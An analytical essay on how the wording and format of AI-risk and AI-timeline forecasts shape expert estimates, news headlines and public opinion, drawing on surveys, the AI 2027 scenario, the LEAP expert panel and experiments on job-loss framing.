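An employee of the institute, replying to this worry in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers support this. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, and their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, so they did not limit themselves to whole percentages.

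Asking for odds could affect experts less than the public and still have a large effect, but only asking them would show how large. If odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. Track records are little help here, because checking a forecaster's calibration at "1 in a million" would take millions of predictions. The experts and superforecasters did substantially better than the public on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This is a reason to trust their judgment in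 general, but only a weak reason to trust their very small probabilities.

The format also affects any experiment that measures how much a forecast changes people's minds. The same person, with the same vague belief, could update in opposite directions depending on how the researcher asked for their prior. Suppose the researcher shows them the superforecasters' 0.38%. If they have just written 2%, the forecast is lower than their own figure and they may become less worried, but if a different format led them to write 1 in 30 million, the forecast is more than 100,000 times higher than theirs.

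### Asking for a year or a probability

Surveys about AI timelines have a related problem, because they can fix the probability and ask for a year ("When will there be a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Both questions are about the same probability distribution, so a person with consistent beliefs who gives 2045 as the 50% date should also put the chance by 2045 at 50%.

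In their surveys, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. Answers for fixed years tended to imply later dates. Because the assignment was random, differences between the researchers are unlikely to explain this. Why the effect runs in this direction is less clear. People may hesitate to give a probability as high as 90% for anything, which would make forecasts for fixed years later. They may also hesitate to name a year centuries away when asked when the probability will reach 90%, which would make those forecasts earlier.

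Forecasts from 2026 use both forms. In August, the AI Futures Project gave the dates by which it put the probability of an Automated Coder at 10%, 50% and 90%. In November, it fixed the year instead, giving a probability of 35–65% before 2028. Readers who compare forecasts across the two forms may mistake some of the framing effect for disagreement or a change of mind.

Forecasts on other subjects provide some evidence about which form works better. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys. Participants forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a given day. In one format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they gave five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of not exceeding.

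The fixed-probability format distinguished good forecasters from bad ones more reliably than the fixed-range format. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and fifth with fixed probabilities, but only 17% with fixed ranges. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the fixed-range format gives good and bad forecasters similar scores when an outcome falls where most people expected it. When the outcome falls far from there, the only perfect scores go to poor forecasters who had put all their probability on an extreme range.

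These results favour fixed probabilities for identifying good forecasters. They don't establish that the format would produce more accurate AGI dates, since a format can rank forecasters reliably while shifting all their answers in the same direction. The format also confused some participants, whose five values did not rise from the 5% point to the 95% point as they must. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive also has no 50% date to report. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel avoids this problem by asking for dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

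### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey found a still larger framing effect. Researchers who were asked about tasks gave a 50% date of 2047, while different researchers who were asked about occupations gave 2116.

The date for occupations should not have been later than the date for tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, the tasks should take longer, because they include things nobody does for a living. Both questions were about what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption should not have delayed the date for occupations.

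Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, since "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions. The questions also differed in what came before them. Before forecasting when all occupations could be automated, researchers considered several particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate is likely to give a late date for automating all of them. "Every task" is more abstract and may not bring any particular obstacle to mind.

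The 2022 survey showed the same gap, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Within a year, these moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively, so researchers were responding to AI's progress under either wording. The gap is much smaller for earlier dates. In 2023, the date for a 10% chance was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The wording therefore matters most for the distant part of the timeline, where researchers had the least evidence.

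These dates are outdated, since the researchers gave them before the advances of 2025 and 2026, but the wording problem remains. The panel's 2026 definition of AGI combines tasks and occupations in one question, because it sets a standard for the tasks within each job. Panelists' answers could differ by decades depending on whether they pictured a long list of tasks or the profession that is hardest to automate.

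### Reading a number someone else has given

Format also matters when people read a forecast rather than produce one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes a common mistake with odds, in which some people think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. The research behind this is about health, but people could make the same mistake with AI forecasts. The experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI is about 1 in 33, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263, so a reader who made this mistake would think the superforecasters were more worried.

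The most extensive experiments on reactions to numbers about AI concern unemployment. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, reports seven online experiments with 1,907 participants in China. In the first, 322 people read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group read only the total. Another also read a list of the sectors that would lose the jobs: logistics, manufacturing, education and arts, office administration, sales, financial management and "other". A third group read the list with a percentage for each sector, from 7% to 10%, adding up to 58%.

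Everyone then rated the likelihood of AI unemployment from 0 to 100 and answered ten seven-point questions about how threatening AI is. The group that saw sector percentages rated AI unemployment as less likely and AI as less threatening than either other group did. The list of sectors without percentages made no significant difference. Which text people read accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived threat and 7% in perceived likelihood.

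The other six experiments compared the list of sectors with and without percentages. The last column of the table shows the difference in average threat divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat, sectors only | Threat, sectors with percentages | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 4.86 | 4.27 | 0.44 |
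| 3 | 266 | 4.71 | 4.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 268 | 4.65 | 4.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 264 | 4.60 | 4.21 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 261 | 4.59 | 3.95 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 260 | 4.39 | 3.93 | 0.44 |

The effects are small to moderate but consistent. The third experiment used only two sectors, services at 28% and everything else at 30%, to check that the effect did not depend on single-digit percentages. In the fourth, the group given percentages read a slightly worse forecast, 59% of jobs instead of 58%, and still felt less threatened.

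The percentages also affected people's other opinions. In the sixth experiment, participants who saw percentages supported AI research policies more than those who did not (an average of 5.25 against 4.68). In the seventh, those who saw percentages were more willing to recommend jobs with high exposure to AI to a friend or relative (3.70 against 3.17) and slightly less willing to recommend jobs with low exposure (4.85 against 5.08).

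### Averaging where people should add

Wu and colleagues suggest that people given a bare list add, treating each sector as more evidence that mass unemployment is coming, while people given percentages average them. The average of the seven sector figures is about 8%, which makes mass unemployment seem much less likely than 58% does.

If everyone averaged, however, the likelihood ratings would have fallen much further than they did. In the fifth experiment, the mean rating was 61 without percentages and 56 with them. A few people making a large error could produce that drop, since the mean would fall by about five points if about one person in eleven answered 8 instead of 61. The ratings were also more spread out in the group that saw percentages, as one would expect if a minority gave very low answers.

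Research on a similar effect supports this explanation. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor on an imaginary infection. Participants read that the chance of catching it from a flea bite was 58%, and some also read separate percentages for each species of flea. Those who saw the breakdown judged infection less likely on average. But most of them still answered near 58%, and a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the difference.

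Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. The breakdown had no detectable effect among those who mentioned the 58% total. Among the rest, the effect was very large, at 1.17 standard deviations. Some of them averaged the figures, and others brought in outside knowledge, such as the possibility that infections go unreported. The effect is real, but it probably reflects a misunderstanding by some readers more than a slight shift in everyone's feelings.

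The unemployment experiments are also harder to interpret because their percentages are shares of jobs, not chances that something will happen. The flea scenario has a correct answer of 58%, but a forecast that AI will replace 58% of jobs does not include the probability of that outcome, so a reader could reasonably think it almost certain or almost impossible. Yet average likelihood ratings in the fourth and fifth experiments were all between 56 and 62. Many participants may have reused the 58 they had just read, and Wu and colleagues raise anchoring as a possibility.

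The wording may have caused confusion too. In the English translation, participants read that 28% of the replaced positions would come from services and 30% from all other industries. Those two shares should add up to 100%, since every replaced position is in one group or the other. The experimenters evidently meant shares of all jobs. A careful reader who noticed the problem might have trusted the forecast less, and so felt less threatened, without averaging anything. That might even help explain the fifth experiment, in which the percentages lowered perceived threat only among people comfortable with ambiguous information, whom Wu and colleagues expect to process such details more thoroughly. (The preprint's conclusion attributes the effect to the opposite group, but its own analysis contradicts that.)

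The experiments therefore do not show how people react to a probability of transformative AI, but they do suggest a risk in publishing such a probability broken into parts. The invented forecaster from earlier gives yearly chances of 20%, 15%, 10% and 8% for 2027 to 2030, which add up to 53% over the four years. A reader who averages them will think the total is about 13%.

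## What gets lost when a forecast becomes a headline?

Most people see AI forecasts in headlines or summaries, which can leave out the date, the conditions attached to the forecast, or any sign that the figure was one person's guess. Journalists are not always to blame; in one of the four cases that follow, the institute that ran the survey misdescribed its own result.

### A scenario set in 2027

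*AI 2027* tells a story, with dates, about one possible course of events. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and by December is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the leading company races on, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and, with some luck, makes its AI safe.

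In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland explained why the scenario was set in 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's median when the two began drafting in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still considered 2027 at least close to the most likely year. The scenario drew more attention than Lifland had expected, most of it positive, and some people who disagreed with it still thought it worth reading.

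In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that doom had slipped. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the errors it had found in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
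- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure, the date the new model gives when every input takes its median value.
- The same four newspapers presented a date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's inputs.

The first error was avoidable, since the scenario mentions its authors' uncertainty several times. The second is easier to make. The invented forecaster from earlier has a modal year of 2027 and a median of 2030. A journalist who printed the mode one spring and the median the next winter would report a three-year delay, even though the forecaster had not changed any probabilities.

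The date a model gives when run with median inputs is a third kind of figure, and it can differ from the other two. Suppose AI has to pass through two independent stages, each of which takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%. The median for each stage is one year, so a model run with median inputs gives two years. But the chance that both stages are short is only 36%, and the median total is eleven years. The AI Futures Project's model has many more inputs, and the group warns that its two figures sometimes differ significantly.

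The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring the delay from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates it by about a year. Someone who measured from 2027 to Lifland's new median of January 2035, thinking both dates were Kokotajlo's, would report a delay of eight years.

Inc's headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", also gives the date for the arrival of superintelligence as the date of extinction. Even in the worse ending, people survive until 2030. Lifland gives less than a 50% chance that AI with goals of its own would kill everyone.

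One could reply to the group's complaints that the title invited the misreading. A title has no room for a range, and a reader who remembers one thing about *AI 2027* will remember the year. Lifland largely accepts this. He told the podcast that the name was "definitely a contributing factor" in people's focus on dates, which was stronger than the team had anticipated. The group also conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, so a reporter would have had to search for comparable figures. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

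The defence of the title is that people read stories, and a story needs dates. Lifland thinks many readers changed their views in the right direction overall, even if they fixed on the wrong detail. He offers no measurement to support this impression of his own audience.

### A share of panelists reported as a probability

In the second case, the problem arose before any newspaper was involved. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results from LEAP, its expert panel, and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

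The panelists had answered a different question: after reading descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, they estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

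Three hypothetical panelists show how far apart the two can be. Each calculates the expected share by weighing what the panel would say if progress is rapid against what it would say if it isn't.

| | Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 10% | 95% | 15% | 9.5% + 13.5% = 23% |
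| Carla | 40% | 50% | 5% | 20% + 3% = 23% |

All three write "23%", though Carla's probability of rapid progress is four times Ben's. Only Ana's answer equals her probability, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Ben expects some enthusiasts to choose "rapid" whatever happens, and Carla expects the panel to be split even if progress is rapid. The arithmetic assumes that panelists report the average share they expect. If Ana reported the most likely share, she would write 0%, since she sees a 77% chance that nobody will choose "rapid".

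The words "best matching" also matter. The panelists of 2030 will choose from three descriptions, with no option for "none of these". Someone could choose "rapid" because AI had transformed software and medicine, even if it had not written one good novel. The chance that the rapid scenario is the closest of the three must therefore be higher than the chance that everything in it comes true, but the announcement read as though it were reporting the latter.

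One of the report's authors, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, agreed to add the "best matching" qualifier but defended presenting the results as probabilities. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can check what the panel concludes and reward panelists for accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't make a vote share a probability. The institute could have asked for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, which it could also check in 2030.

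Bouchard raised the problem of vote shares on November 20. By December 2 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, after some persuasion from another forum user, titotal. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. That is accurate, but it isn't what most readers want to know. They can't work out the panelists' own probability of rapid progress from the published answers without knowing how each panelist expected the others to vote. Some panelists may also have skimmed the long question and simply given their probability of rapid progress, in which case the original announcement described their answers better than the correction does.

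Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, so the options might have pulled everyone's answers towards faster progress. The institute's author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. That part of the scenario no longer looks extreme. By the time of Lifland's AXRP interview, METR estimated that AI had an even chance of completing coding tasks that take people 14 hours, though METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. The options may still have anchored people's answers, and testing for this would require a second version of the question with a less ambitious slow scenario.

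### "Researchers think there's a 5% chance"

In early January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The figure came from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, a research organisation. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and half the respondents answered 5% or more.

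The headlines left out disempowerment. A researcher who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines would give a high probability on the survey, and the headlines would report it as the chance that everyone dies.

The headlines also presented a median as a shared opinion. If 49% of researchers answered 0%, 2% answered 5% and 49% answered 50%, the median would be 5%, even though only 2% of them gave that answer. The real answers were probably less divided, but someone who reads "researchers think there's a 5% chance" can't tell whether researchers agree that the risk is small or disagree about whether it is large.

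Other reports of such surveys use 10% instead of 5%, and both figures can be right, even for the same survey, because they answer slightly different questions. On one version of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so the median answer was at least 10%. A writer can therefore choose the more striking figure without misquoting anything. Readers can also confuse the two numbers in a sentence such as "half of researchers see a 10% risk", where "half" is the share of researchers and "10%" is how likely they think the event is.

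Critics told Scientific American that the problems started with the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Respondents had to assume in some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and he argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, later regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously.

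Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She responded to concerns about bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Her team had also invited researchers from more conferences because of complaints that earlier surveys were too small.

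The funding objection is weak by itself, because it doesn't identify a question that pushed answers up. Dietterich's point about framing is stronger, because the wording of such questions can change the answers a lot. The results also depend on who replied. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspects that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to answer. That could bias the result in either direction, since a researcher who thinks extinction is nonsense may be as keen to say so as one who fears it.

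Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. If he is right, 5% is the median of many quick judgments, and the headline made researchers' opinions sound like a finding about AI.

Scientific American's headline went further than its article by stating as fact that the survey exaggerates the risk. The article quotes researchers who worry that the survey may be biased, but it doesn't establish what an accurate number would be.

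### More than 10% within a decade

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said the risk from existing models was low.

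Hubinger's estimate has four parts: whose it is, how large it is, the period it covers and the event. News outlets kept different parts:

- A BBC report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes, kept all four, including the words "he believes".
- The headline of McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, for Fox Business, kept all four as well, but the summary underneath said only that AI "could wipe out humanity within the next decade".
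- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the decade out of its headline.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, for the local news site SFist, dropped "more than" and wrote in the opening sentence that the risk applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition, although the article goes on to quote the post in full.
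- The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) had no number or period in its headline, and turned one researcher's estimate into a warning from several.
- Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, for Scripps News, had a summary that said AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade", with no probability.

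When "the next decade" becomes "the decade", many readers would take the period to end in 2030 rather than September 2036. In *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a small AI news site, Chen (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, though the article's list of key points reports both men's statements correctly. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4.3%, less than half the headline's figure. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he gave no figure for 2030.

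Dropping the probability matters more, because "AI could kill all humans" is true whether the chance is 0.1% or 90%, and the dispute is about which figure is closer to the right one.

Hubinger's number was ordinary within the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's of up to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are not all estimates of the same event, and Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, which makes it more alarming than a 10% estimate with no time limit. Still, a reader who already knew the other estimates should have changed their own only a little after hearing his. The statement about the missing plan was probably the more informative part of the post, because it came from the person in charge of the work.

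Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios describes a panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Axios attributes the panic to a difference in interpretation. People inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears a safety alarm. People would react the same way, and refuse to board, if an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety gave a plane a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

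The contrast is useful, but it makes the public sound more mistaken than it was. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone, so anyone who took this as an alarm understood him. The aircraft comparison also misleads, because an engineer's failure rate comes from tests and past flights, while Hubinger's estimate is a personal degree of belief about something that has never happened. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume that it is an expert estimate backed by data. Some reporters did tell readers that the estimate was personal, including Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

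Gold concludes that people at AI companies should warn the public without giving numbers. That would prevent false precision, but it would leave readers with "AI could kill all humans", which is how headlines without a number already read. Gold also goes too far in saying that the number has no evidence behind it. A forecaster has no past AI extinctions to count, but can draw on how current systems behave and how well alignment methods work. Readers can't tell from a post of a few sentences how much of that evidence went into the 10%.

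Other outsiders understood the words but doubted the motive. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. If the forecast is marketing, the number is not evidence about AI. This suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he was leaving the industry and attacking his former employers.

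Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that the researchers are sincere but thinks their manner makes their sincerity hard to believe. Wennerberg thinks Hubinger mentioned extinction in the tone of "a fun little factoid". In November another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote in a long and carefully qualified post that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg writes that most people who believed such a thing would be out of their minds with fear. Researchers see calm as a sign of careful thought, but an outsider can reasonably take it as a sign that they don't mean what they say. A headline removes the explanation and the qualifications, and such a reader still doesn't see the fear they expect.

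### Whether the coverage changed anyone's mind

Headlines are not a reliable guide to public opinion about AI risk. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that anyone following the news in September could be forgiven for thinking that AI was about to wipe out humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' warnings. But SmarterArticles points out that the public already agreed with the warning, since 53% had called the destruction of humanity likely eleven months before Hubinger's post. At the end of September, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the two polls asked different questions, so the difference between these shares doesn't measure the effect of the news.

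The rise in concern among liberals that YouGov found comes from a repeated question, but the two surveys are three years apart, and a great deal happened in AI between them. In a separate poll taken on September 18–21, less than two weeks after the resignation, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The same story may have affected these groups differently, or they may have disagreed just as much in August.

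The four cases are also a biased sample of reporting. People wrote about them because something went wrong or because the story was very big, and nobody publishes a list of the articles that reported a median correctly. The cases show that particular errors happen and at which step each one happened, but they don't give an error rate. Gold, Tenbarge and Wennerberg are readers too, but their opinions were strong enough that they published them. Their reactions show that people can read the same post as a measurement, as marketing or as a joke in poor taste. We don't know how many people read it each way.

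To test which of these losses matter, researchers could show one group Hubinger's post, another the headline with the date of 2030, and a third the headline with no number, then ask everyone what Hubinger had estimated, for what period and on what basis. Losing "more than" might make no difference, while losing the year or the words "I personally think" might change the answers a great deal. Asking participants for their own estimate before and after reading would also show whether a misquoted forecast changes their estimates more than an accurate one.

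## Does hearing that AI is near change expectations or policy views?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different arrival dates for transformative AI and measured whether the nearer dates worried them more. This is the most direct test so far of how the public responds to a timeline. UC Merced, Menon's university, reprints the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article in the announcement *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) and describes the design in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

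### The same event in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short vignette in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no date. The vignettes did not give probabilities, so readers had to decide for themselves whether the year was nearly certain or a best guess.

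Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

The nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three vignette groups and compared them with the control group, they found that the vignettes had raised concern about technological unemployment but had not changed policy support.

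The university's longer article is inconsistent about how the separate dates affected worry. According to an early passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but according to a later one, only the 2060 vignette raised worry significantly. The abstract supports the later passage, since it reports no general increase in concern from shorter timelines. Most likely all three vignettes raised concern by a similar small amount, and only the 2060 group happened to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pooled comparison can detect a small shared effect because it has three times as many vignette readers. If this explanation is right, people reacted to a reminder that AI may take jobs, and the year made little difference.

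Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They could be right, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not show that the two vignettes had different effects. With three vignettes and several outcomes, it would also be unsurprising for one result to be significant by chance.

### How small an effect could they have found?

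A rough calculation shows what the experiment could detect. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was √(2/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 0.16 standard deviations here. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, that is eight percentage points. Pooling the three vignette groups lowers the threshold to about 0.13 standard deviations, or six and a half points. (Adjusting for age, party and so on would lower both somewhat.)

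Menon and Zhang would therefore almost certainly have detected an effect as large as those in Wu and colleagues' unemployment experiments (0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations). They would probably have missed a four-point rise in support for a basic income, which can be enough to decide a referendum. Their null result is good evidence that a date in a short text does not change public opinion much, but only weak evidence that it has no effect.

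### How far people move towards an expert's figure

A forecast date can change someone's policy views through their beliefs only if they at least partly accept it. An experiment on job losses gives some idea of how far people accept expert estimates. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They asked what percentage of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. One group then read that "a well-known study" estimated that AI could replace 14% of jobs "in the future", and another group read the same sentence with 47%. Everyone then answered the questions again.

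People were randomly assigned which figure to read, so the difference between the groups gives an average learning weight, which is the share of the gap that people closed. The last two columns show this weight multiplied by the 33-point difference between the two figures.

| Horizon | Learning weight, US | Learning weight, Japan | Effect of reading 47% instead of 14%, US | The same, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
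| 1 year | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

These weights are very small. On the ten-year question, 46% of American and 59% of Japanese participants repeated their original estimate exactly. On the one-year question, about 20% of American and 10% of Japanese participants moved their estimates away from the expert figure.

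Ignoring this figure was often reasonable, though. Aoki and colleagues left out the study's name so that trust in particular sources would not affect the results, and they gave no date because the original estimates had none. An anonymous figure about "the future" has little bearing on next year, which may be why people gave it more weight at longer horizons. The researchers also changed the estimates' meaning by describing jobs "exposed" to automation as jobs that AI could replace. People might well give more weight to a dated forecast from a named expert.

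Americans who were confident in their ten-year estimate updated less, as Bayes' rule predicts. Their learning weight was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 among those who were not confident. Engineers, people with higher incomes and people who used generative AI privately also updated less, possibly because they already knew more or thought they did.

The experiment also shows why a researcher who compares before-and-after answers without a randomly assigned comparison could easily mistake other changes for persuasion. Among Americans who read the same figure, those whose ten-year estimates started ten points higher came down by an average of 1.9 points more. In Aoki and colleagues' model, the expert figure accounts for only 0.7 of those points. The other 1.2 points appeared whichever figure people read, as would happen if some people first gave a number they did not firmly believe and then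 a more ordinary one.

### Why the year made so little difference

With a learning weight of that size, Menon and Zhang's vignettes could hardly have changed policy views by changing beliefs about when AI will arrive. A hypothetical participant who expects AI to replace most workers in 2045 and gives the vignette a weight of 0.1 would move their date to about 2043 after reading "2026", or to the middle of 2046 after reading "2060". The vignettes' dates are 34 years apart, but the resulting expectations differ by less than four years, and few people would want a different welfare system because of such a small difference.

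This fits what Menon and Zhang observed. According to UC Merced, participants who read about rapid progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but not by enough to alter their views meaningfully. Because the vignette convinced almost nobody, the experiment cannot show whether people who do come to expect transformative AI within two years would become very worried and demand new laws.

People may have resisted the near dates for opposite reasons. Some presumably found it absurd in March 2024 that AI would replace nurses by 2026, while others may already have expected AI to advance that soon. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected "artificial general intelligence" within two years. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) later found that the average American worker saw a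 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. An average across both groups can hide their different reactions. Comparing the vignettes' effects on people who had expected early dates and people who had expected late ones would reveal them, if the researchers had asked for those dates beforehand.

Menon and Zhang frame their study with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Someone moving house next year might think about a fresh start, but by the day before the move they are thinking about boxes and a van. The distance can be temporal, spatial, social (the event will happen to people unlike me) or hypothetical (it probably won't happen). The theory suggests that losing work to AI in 2026 should be easier to picture than losing it in 2060, and so more worrying.

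The "so" in that sentence is an extra assumption, because the theory is about how concretely people think, and a concrete picture can be reassuring. A teacher who imagines an actual classroom run by a chatbot may conclude that it won't work. The vignettes may also have changed two kinds of distance at once. Moving the date from 2060 to 2026 brings the event closer in time, but if readers find 2026 implausible, it also makes the event more hypothetical, and the two effects could cancel out. The results are stronger evidence against the practical advice to stress how near AI is than against the theory. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and without that information we can't tell which explanation is right.

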